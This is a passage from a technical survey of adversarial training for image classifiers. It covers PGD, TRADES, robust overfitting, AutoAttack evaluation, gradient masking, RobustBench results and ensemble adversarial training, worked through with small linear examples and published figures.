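# Generating Data for Adversarial Training and Its Effect on the Robustness of Image Classifiers

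## Adversarial training and the data it uses

Adversarial training is a method for making an image classifier keep its prediction when someone deliberately makes a small change to an image. An image classifier here is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions match the labels on a fixed set of images. Adversarial training adds an attack before each adjustment. An algorithm searches close to every training image for a version that the current network gets badly wrong, and the adjustment then fits the weights to that version.

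Adversarial training is about a decade old, and *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still counts it among the most effective empirical defences, those supported by tests rather than proofs. It is still far from solving the problem. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs that is the field's main benchmark, the best clean accuracy (the share of unmodified test images classified correctly) is close to 100%. Robust accuracy, the share classified correctly after a stated attack, is much lower. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached a then-record 74% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Much of the recent work on closing this gap has focused on the training images.

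### Adversarial examples, budgets and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to an ordinary one but that a model misclassifies. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such inputs by searching for the change that most increased a network's prediction error. The changes were hardly visible. The same change could also cause a second network, trained on a different subset of the data, to misclassify the input.

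The experiments use two norms to measure how close a perturbed image is to the original. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 128/255, or about 0.5. An attacker can use all of it on one pixel value or spread it evenly across all 3,072 values in the image, changing each by a little over 2 levels. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, well over that budget. Robust accuracies under the two norms are therefore not comparable.

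Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the target network's weights and can compute exactly how its error responds to each pixel. A transfer attacker lacks the weights, so they compute the perturbation on another network (the source model) and hope it also works on the target. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. A seven-step white-box attack cut that to 50.0%, and a twenty-step one to 45.8%. The seven-step attack left accuracy at 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy of the network, and at 86.0% when computed on a copy with only ordinary training. Transferred examples can therefore be nearly harmless to a robust network, depending on the source model, which matters when choosing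 them as training data.

Most of the experiments use one of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and networks from one family, WideResNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck" (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes, so it has only 500 training images per class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images according to the ImageNet (2017) challenge page. Researchers normally test on the validation images because the labels of the official test set are not public, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains. WideResNet, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), uses fewer but wider layers. Each network's name gives its depth and width,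 so WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers, each ten times the basic width. It has 36.5 million parameters.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

The mechanics are easiest to follow on a classifier with three inputs and no hidden layers. Let its weights be (2, −1, 0.5), and let it answer "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The input (0.3, 0.2, 0.4), which really is a cat, gets the score

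2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

Suppose an attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2. Because each input contributes to the score separately, the attacker lowers the score most by moving every input 0.2 against the sign of its weight, so the first and third go down and the second goes up. The perturbed input is (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), and its score is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1, which changes the label to "dog". The score has fallen from 0.6 by 0.7, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5). Any budget above 0.6/3.5, or about 0.17, is enough to flip this label.

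The label flips mainly because of the direction of the change. If each input instead moves by 0.2 in a random direction, only one of the eight possible combinations flips the label. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the score can fall by at most 0.2 × √5.25, about 0.46, and the label stays "cat".

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to show why images are so vulnerable to small perturbations. For a linear model with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. The effects of random noise on the score mostly cancel out. Adversarial perturbations with ε = 0.25, on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, raised the error of their linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

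Over a short distance, a deep network behaves approximately like a linear model, with its gradient as the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this approximation. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This produces the exact worst case for a linear model, but only an approximation of it, sometimes a poor one, for a deep network.

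### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues put attack and training into one formula. Write θ for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for a perturbation, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the prediction is wrong. Adversarial training tries to solve

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

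In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss for the current weights. The trainer solves the outer minimisation to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss were near zero, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on those images.

The usual tool for the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats the update

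next x′ = Π( x′ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x′) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is simple clipping: any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the allowed range, and any value outside the valid pixel range goes back inside it. Take the linear example again with α = 0.15, starting for simplicity at the original input. The first step reaches (0.15, 0.35, 0.25), where the score is 0.075 and the answer still "cat". The second step would land on (0, 0.5, 0.1), which is 0.3 away from the start in every coordinate, so the projection pulls it back to (0.1, 0.4, 0.2). That is the worst case found above, and further steps stay there.

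Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven attack steps of size 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. These settings have changed little since. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten steps of the same size for the same budget, and a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence about what gradient-based attacks can find, but the test would have missed a higher peak that no gradient leads to. Using fewer attack steps is riskier. When they trained networks with single-step FGSM at large perturbation budgets, the networks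 overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

For the outer problem, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image and updates the weights as usual. One update of the linear classifier shows how this differs from ordinary training. The example uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)) for a cat, and a learning rate of 1. An ordinary update, computed at the original input, changes the weights to about (2.11, −0.93, 0.64). An adversarial update, computed at (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), changes them to about (2.05, −0.79, 0.61). Both raise the clean score from 0.6 to 0.70. But the ordinary update also raises the sum of the absolute weights to 3.68, so the worst-case score is still negative, at −0.03. The adversarial update lowers the sum to 3.45 and raises the worst-case score to +0.01, so no perturbation within the budget changes the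 label. In a deep network, the worst perturbation changes as the weights change, so the trainer has to rerun the attack at each iteration.

### TRADES and the role of β

Training only on perturbed images costs clean accuracy, and the min-max objective has no setting to control how much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, supplied one. They split robust error into two parts: natural error, from images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and boundary error, from images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a wrong answer. The cat in the linear example was a boundary error before the update. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each part:

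L(f(x), y) + β · the maximum over x′ within ε of x of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ).

Here f(x) is the network's set of label probabilities for the image x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any change in the prediction between the clean image and its worst neighbour, whether or not the prediction was right. Zhang and colleagues wrote the multiplier as 1/λ, but later papers, such as *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), call it β. The attack uses PGD to maximise the second term. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because at x itself the divergence and its gradient are both zero.

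Raising β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and the trade-off worsens as β grows. On CIFAR-10 with a small network (ResNet-18), Zhang and colleagues found that raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising β further to 5 increased robust accuracy only to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy to 81.7%. Record attempts tend to use values at the high end of this range. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, trained with β = 5.

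The second term contains no label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version for extra unlabelled images that uses the predictions of an ordinarily trained classifier in place of the missing labels.

### Robust overfitting

Training for longer rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it can reduce robustness in adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate and then declines, while the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. They named this robust overfitting. It is easy to miss because clean accuracy stays stable.

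The table shows robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, converted from their error rates. "Final" is the average over the last five epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
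| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figure is the least reliable because the final accuracy varied by almost nine points from epoch to epoch. The effect also appeared under ℓ2 attacks, where CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.9%.

The finding cast doubt on some earlier comparisons. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, apparently well ahead of plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of its schedule and got 49.4%. They then stopped plain PGD training at its best point and got 57.7% against the same kind of attack. Most of the apparent advantage had come from the choice of stopping point. When two training sets are compared, the effect of stopping at different points can also easily be mistaken for an effect of the data.

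Early stopping is also the remedy that needs the least computation. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked robust accuracy on them and kept the best version of the network. With a ResNet-18, this version reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the version chosen using the test set itself. Penalties on large weights did no better, nor did two popular ways of altering the training images: cutout, which masks out a patch, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images with machine-assigned labels, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

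That result fits theoretical work, summarised in *Does Order Matter* (2026), in which robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve it. Huang and colleagues say the most effective remedy so far is arguably a large number of images from diffusion models, a type of image generator.

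### Three meanings of "generating data"

Papers on adversarial training use "generating data" for three different jobs, and results about one of them say little about the others.

The most common way to generate data for adversarial training is to perturb existing images during training, as PGD does. At each iteration, the method chooses a nearby version of each image for the network to train on. On CIFAR-10, all of these perturbed copies come from the same 50,000 photographs. Generating them adds computation to every iteration. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one, and Zhang and colleagues give a typical slowdown of more than ten times for adversarial training as a whole.

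*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* belongs to a line of work that reduces computation by running PGD on only some of the images in each batch. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, add perturbations computed on other pretrained, fixed networks. A trainer could compute these perturbations once and store them, but the examples no longer adapt to the weaknesses of the network being trained.

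A second task is to build a robust dataset, a fixed set of images altered so that ordinary training on them yields some robustness without generating attacks during training. Such a dataset tests whether images alone can transfer robustness from one network to another. Nearly all of the extra computation comes at the start, because the builder typically needs an adversarially trained network and then has to optimise each image against it. After that, training each new classifier takes no more computation than ordinary training. The method therefore saves computation only when many networks are trained on the same set.

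The remaining approach is to add new images, either real photographs from elsewhere or pictures from a generative model, and perturb them in the same way as the originals. This tests whether the network lacked enough different images to learn from, as robust overfitting suggests. It still requires computing the attack, and the new images must also be obtained. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) reports 0.06 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with EDM, a widely used diffusion model, on a single graphics card. At that rate, a million images take about 17 hours and 50 million take about five weeks. ImageNet pictures took between 1 and 7 seconds each, so even at 1 second each, the 4 million that Huang and colleagues generated would occupy one card for 46 days.

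Images need to be generated only once, and other groups can reuse them. Huang and colleagues, for example, ran their CIFAR experiments on images that an earlier team had released. The computation used in training is harder to share. It depends on how many images pass through the network, each with its own attack, so enlarging the dataset doesn't add computation to an iteration. But very large datasets tend to go with very long training runs. The 74% network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which classifies 32-by-32-pixel images, trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

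## Measuring clean and robust accuracy

Clean and robust accuracy both depend on the network and its training schedule, and robust accuracy also depends on the attack. A researcher has to hold all of these fixed to find out what a new training set adds.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The budget and norm matter most. In Huang and colleagues' comparisons, a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images has a robust accuracy of 88.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 67.3% at 8/255. Changing the norm can also reverse a ranking. The robust accuracy of a larger WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images is 3.4 points higher than that of the WRN-28-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but half a point lower at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

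Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value because an image counts as robust whenever the attack fails, and weak attacks fail often. Computing the exact value is intractable even for very small networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard. For their larger experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack, which needs much less compute than AutoAttack and gives results about one point higher. Testing one dataset with PGD and another with AutoAttack would therefore create a difference of about one point that the data didn't cause.

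Most CIFAR-10 results use all 10,000 test images. Attacks on ImageNet are slow, so researchers often use a subset. Croce and Hein (2020) used 1,000 ImageNet images in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. With that few images, chance alone can move a result by a percentage point or more.

The choice of network can affect robust accuracy more than the choice of data. The tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the *RobustBench* software include three CIFAR-10 networks that one team trained with 100 million generated images. The smallest, a ResNet-18 variant, has a robust accuracy of 58.5%, compared with 63.4% for a WRN-28-10 and 66.1% for a WRN-70-16.

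Training length has a smaller effect, but it can account for most of an apparent improvement. Huang and colleagues added a training signal taken from a diffusion model's internal features, which raised robust accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1% with one million generated images and 400 epochs. But the same network without the signal reached 64.0% when trained for 800 epochs.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint, the saved version of the network that is tested, also has to be the same because of robust overfitting.

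### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because PGD often overestimated robustness. PGD's strength depends on a step size the evaluator must choose, and its usual loss can give useless gradients. AutoAttack needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with an automatic step size that starts at twice the budget. At set points in its 100 iterations (the 22nd, the 41st, the 57th and so on, at shrinking intervals), it checks its progress. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.
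- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same step-size rule with a different loss. It pushes the image towards nine wrong labels, one at a time. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong label, and on larger datasets the attack takes the nine with the highest scores.
- Targeted FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that carries the image across the boundary between the correct label and a chosen wrong one. It succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget.
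- Square Attack is a black-box attack, which means that it uses no gradients. It tries random changes and needs only the network's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, fixes a weakness of cross-entropy. Logits are the scores a network gives to the labels before it converts them into probabilities. For an image with correct label y, the basic form of the loss is

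DLR = −(score of y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Suppose that a cat image scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "frog". The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the prediction nor the DLR loss, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. With the original scores, the probability of "cat" is 87% and the gradient is informative. With the larger scores, the computer rounds that probability to exactly 1 and the others to 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

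The four attacks tend to succeed on different images. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD-DLR left 33.6% of images correctly classified and FAB 31.2%, but the full set of attacks left only 29.4%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, all from recent papers. It measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation.

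### Gradient masking

Many of the largest reductions came from gradient masking, which occurs when a network's gradients no longer help an attacker find harmful perturbations, even though some still exist within the budget. Very large logits can cause this, as in the example above. Rounding the input to a few levels can also cause it by making the gradient zero almost everywhere, and adding randomness can cause it by making the gradient unreliable. Adversarial training with a single-step attack can also produce a form of masking in which the network resists only that attack.

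The table gives the clean accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks and their robust accuracy against each of Croce and Hein's attacks separately, at ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031. One is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The others are defences by Atzmon, Xiao and Pang, each with colleagues. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
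|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

On the Mądry network, the three gradient-based attacks agreed to within half a point, and the black-box attack was weaker, as expected, because it has less information. The cross-entropy attack barely lowered the Atzmon network's accuracy. Croce and Hein found that nearly all of the network's gradient entries were exactly zero, and that dividing its logits by a constant made PGD effective again. The original paper's evaluation avoided this problem and was only three points too high. Against the Xiao network, FAB never succeeded, while the black-box attack did better than every gradient-based one. The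 Pang network had no robustness.

Several checks expose masking:

- A multi-step attack should leave no more accuracy than a single-step one.
- A black-box attack, or one computed on another network, should not beat a white-box attack.
- Attacks with different losses should roughly agree. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD-DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind.
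- Accuracy should fall to chance as the budget grows. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so a classifier that still does better than chance is evidence of a broken attack.
- Few gradient entries should be exactly zero.
- If the classifier is random, the attack should average over that randomness.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a network is robust. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, and testing a new kind of defence may require an adaptive attack, one designed specifically against it.

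### The case of frozen diffusion features

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) looked for an alternative to adversarial training that needs less computation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so its internal features might be less sensitive to small perturbations. They added noise to each input image, passed it through a frozen, pretrained diffusion model, and trained only a small classifier on the resulting features. They acknowledged that their results were below those of the best adversarially trained networks, but training took very little computation. On CIFAR-10, one version had 81% clean accuracy and 46.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

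This classifier draws new noise every time it runs, so an attack based on the gradient from one draw may fail on the next. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which each step of the attack follows the gradient averaged over many draws. Huang and colleagues tested the classifier with a simple EOT attack, and its robust accuracy fell to 17.3%.

The original results already contained warning signs. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than under APGD alone, but it was 46.0% under AutoAttack and 33.4% under APGD. Accuracy was 47.5% under a single-step attack but 81.0% under ten-step PGD, the same as with no attack. The AutoAttack results are also all whole percentages, unlike the results for most of the other attacks. This would be consistent with testing AutoAttack on only a hundred or so images.

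The features may still have some value. Huang and colleagues built a similar classifier with fixed noise, which removes the randomness problem. It withstood small perturbations better than an ordinarily trained network, but it was not competitive with adversarially trained ones.

Such large corrections are common for random classifiers. In seven of the nine cases they tested, Croce and Hein found robust accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure. Six cases involved one type of classifier in which the randomness had little influence, so they attacked those without averaging gradients. For the other three, they averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD, and the largest fall was from 52.8% to 26.3%.

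### RobustBench and its leaders

Croce and colleagues exclude random classifiers from RobustBench because randomness can make standard attacks much less effective. They also exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. As a result, a good defence of an excluded type can't appear on the leaderboard. They accept this limitation because no standard attack is known to work reliably on such defences, and say they will relax the rules if someone develops one.

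For the remaining networks, the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the submitted figures. They flag entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, and if another attack finds a lower robust accuracy, they list that too. On the RobustBench website, they invite outsiders to contribute adaptive attacks, partly to guard against defences that work only against AutoAttack. They also mark leaderboard entries that used extra training data, which gives them a clear advantage.

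The leaders as of May 2026 were:

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Robust | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | CIFAR-10 and 300 million generated images |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 75.2% | 42.7% | CIFAR-100 and images from a diffusion model |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% | Real images, partly masked during pretraining |

For comparison, the ordinarily trained networks in the tables have clean accuracies of 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 76.5% on ImageNet, and a robust accuracy of 0.0% on both.

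The CIFAR-10 leader is the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained it on one real image for every seven generated ones, drawing 500 million samples from the 300 million generated images and so reusing many of them. The CIFAR-100 leader comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by Wang and colleagues (2023), whose diffusion models learned only from the real images in the original training set. The ImageNet leader is a large transformer network trained with MIMIR, a method that begins with masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

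Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) write in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that all the top adversarially robust models on RobustBench use generated data. This is true of the two leading CIFAR models, but apparently not of the leading ImageNet model.

The tables may also lag behind research. In August 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the repository's latest update as March 2025. Still, the best CIFAR-10 network that Huang and colleagues reported in 2026 would not have taken first place. Its robust accuracy was 72.0%, although its clean accuracy of 95.1% was higher than the leader's.

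### Attacked images that also fool people

The benchmark assumes that a perturbation within the budget never changes what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on their own leading network, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

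Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and the average drop was 25%. GPT-4 labelled 44.1% of the attacked images correctly. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule gave 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, as if the attack had changed the object into a different one. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

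The average human accuracy of 90.46% is an estimate, because three people labelled only the 2,629 images that fooled the network. The team assumed that they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly. The three people averaged about 1,675 correct answers, or 64%, so the estimate is (7,371 + 1,675)/10,000, or about 90.5%. The same calculation gives 85.3% for GPT-4.

If these figures are roughly right, 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 is the wrong target. A classifier that labelled every valid image correctly would reach only 92.7%, apart from lucky guesses on the 727 invalid ones. The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues also level off near 90%. Without the invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.5%. Part of the human increase is automatic, because images were removed based on the labellers' own answers.

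The reported drop implies that the three people correctly classified only about 85% to 89% of the clean versions of the images. Roughly a third of their mistakes would therefore probably have occurred without any attack, since these images are tiny and often hard to make out.

The study was also small. Its three human participants all came from the team that built the network, and none had extensive training for the task. It covered one network on one dataset at one budget. AutoAttack tailors its perturbations to the network it attacks, so attacking a different network would produce a different set of invalid images. The team has put some of the images in an online quiz so others can add to the evidence.

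An invalid test image lowers the score of any classifier that keeps to the original label. An invalid training image could do more harm, because the network would learn the wrong label for what the image now shows. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that the attacks used during adversarial training can also produce invalid images.

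## Perturbing training images with other models

Perturbations from a fixed source model don't adapt to the weaknesses of the classifier being trained, but developers can store them and reuse them for many classifiers. Another advantage is that the classifier can't weaken the attack during training, because the source model doesn't change.

### How a classifier can weaken its own attack

A network trained against a single-step attack such as FGSM can reach a low loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget does much harm. Or its loss can become sharply curved near each image, so that the gradient there poorly indicates which perturbations are harmful and the attack finds only harmless ones. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate global minimum. The training itself produces this gradient masking, which leaves the loss on the training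 attack close to zero while the true worst-case loss remains high.

They found it in two ImageNet classifiers, Inception v3 and the larger Inception ResNet v2. The training attack was Step-LL with a budget of 16/256. Step-LL is a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. On an ordinarily trained Inception v3, the loss from Step-LL was 19% of the loss from an iterative attack, and after adversarial training it was 7%. The two attacks also moved the image in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02 after adversarial training. The gradients had become much less informative, but they hadn't vanished, since their average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

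The training protected Inception v3 less than its error under white-box Step-LL indicated. That error fell from 69.6% to 26.6%, but the same attack computed on an ordinary Inception v4 gave an error of 36.3%, and an attack from another network should not be stronger than a white-box one. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the white-box error to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps gave 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient.

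Including the random step in the training attack didn't solve the problem. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network trained this way classified over 90% of images correctly under the training attack, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Training with a multi-step attack avoids the degenerate minimum but requires a lot of computation. Tramèr and colleagues looked for a solution that required less, using fixed source models to perturb the training images.

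### A transferred perturbation in the linear example

The linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gave the cat at (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) a score of 0.6. Suppose a source model has weights (1, −1, −1) and adds a constant of 0.5, so it also classifies the image as "cat", with a score of 0.2. With ε = 0.2, the worst perturbation for the source lowers the first input and raises the other two, which gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.6). The source's score falls to −0.4, which changes its prediction to "dog".

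The target's score falls by 0.5, to 0.1, so its label doesn't change. Its own worst-case perturbation lowered the score by 0.7, to −0.1. The two models' first two weights have the same signs, so changing those inputs lowers the target's score by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6. Their third weights have opposite signs, so changing the third input raises the score by 0.1 instead of lowering it by 0.1.

Training on a fixed perturbation can widen this gap. If the target's weights moved to (1, −1, 2), the stored perturbation would no longer change its score, because the effect of the change to the third input would cancel out the effects of the changes to the other two. A newly computed perturbation would lower the score by 0.8, which is more than before training. The network would have learned to resist one perturbation by relying on an input that the perturbation changes in a way that raises the score.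 Adding a second source model with a positive third weight would prevent this, which is one reason to use several source models.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues combined perturbations from fixed networks with some from the network in training. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take two or three pretrained networks and freeze them. For Inception v3, the sources were an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet, with Inception ResNet v2 added in a second version. For Inception ResNet v2, they were an ordinary copy of the same network and an Inception v3.
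2. For each batch of images, choose the source at random from the frozen networks and the network in training.
3. Replace half of the images in the batch with versions perturbed by Step-LL on that source, and leave the other half clean.
4. Update the weights on the whole batch.
5. After training, test the network on attacks computed on held-out networks that played no part in training. These were an Inception v4 and two other ResNets.

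With two frozen sources, only about one batch in three needs an attack on the current network. Tramèr and colleagues didn't store the other perturbations in advance, so they had to keep all the networks in memory and use smaller batches. Inception v3 also needed 280 passes through the data to converge, compared with 187 for single-step adversarial training.

The table gives error rates, so lower is better. The last column is the highest error among 20 transferred attacks from the held-out networks.

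| Network | Training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two frozen sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three frozen sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
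| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two frozen sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with single-step adversarial training, the ensemble method with two frozen sources lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks by about 7 points for both networks. Error on clean images rose by 1.6 points for Inception v3 and 0.4 points for Inception ResNet v2. The attacks used 10,000 test images, so each error rate under attack has a standard error of about half a point, and the choice of images is very unlikely to explain the 7-point drop. The variation between training runs is unknown.

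Training Inception v3 with a third frozen source lowered the worst transferred error by only 0.6 points and raised the white-box single-step error by 13.3 points. The network's own perturbations made up a quarter of the perturbed images instead of a third. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that the variety of sources adds little.

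Iterative white-box attacks still succeed against these networks. Tramèr and colleagues found error rates similar to those of networks that had single-step adversarial training, on which even two gradient steps caused an error rate of 58.3%. The method therefore helps mainly against attackers who don't have the network's weights.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 contest with such attackers at NIPS, a machine learning conference, averaging 95.3% accuracy on an easy subset of ImageNet. But a defence with a high average can still be very weak against particular attacks. The winner of the final round also averaged 95.3%, yet some attacks cut its accuracy to as little as 11.8%.

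### PubDef

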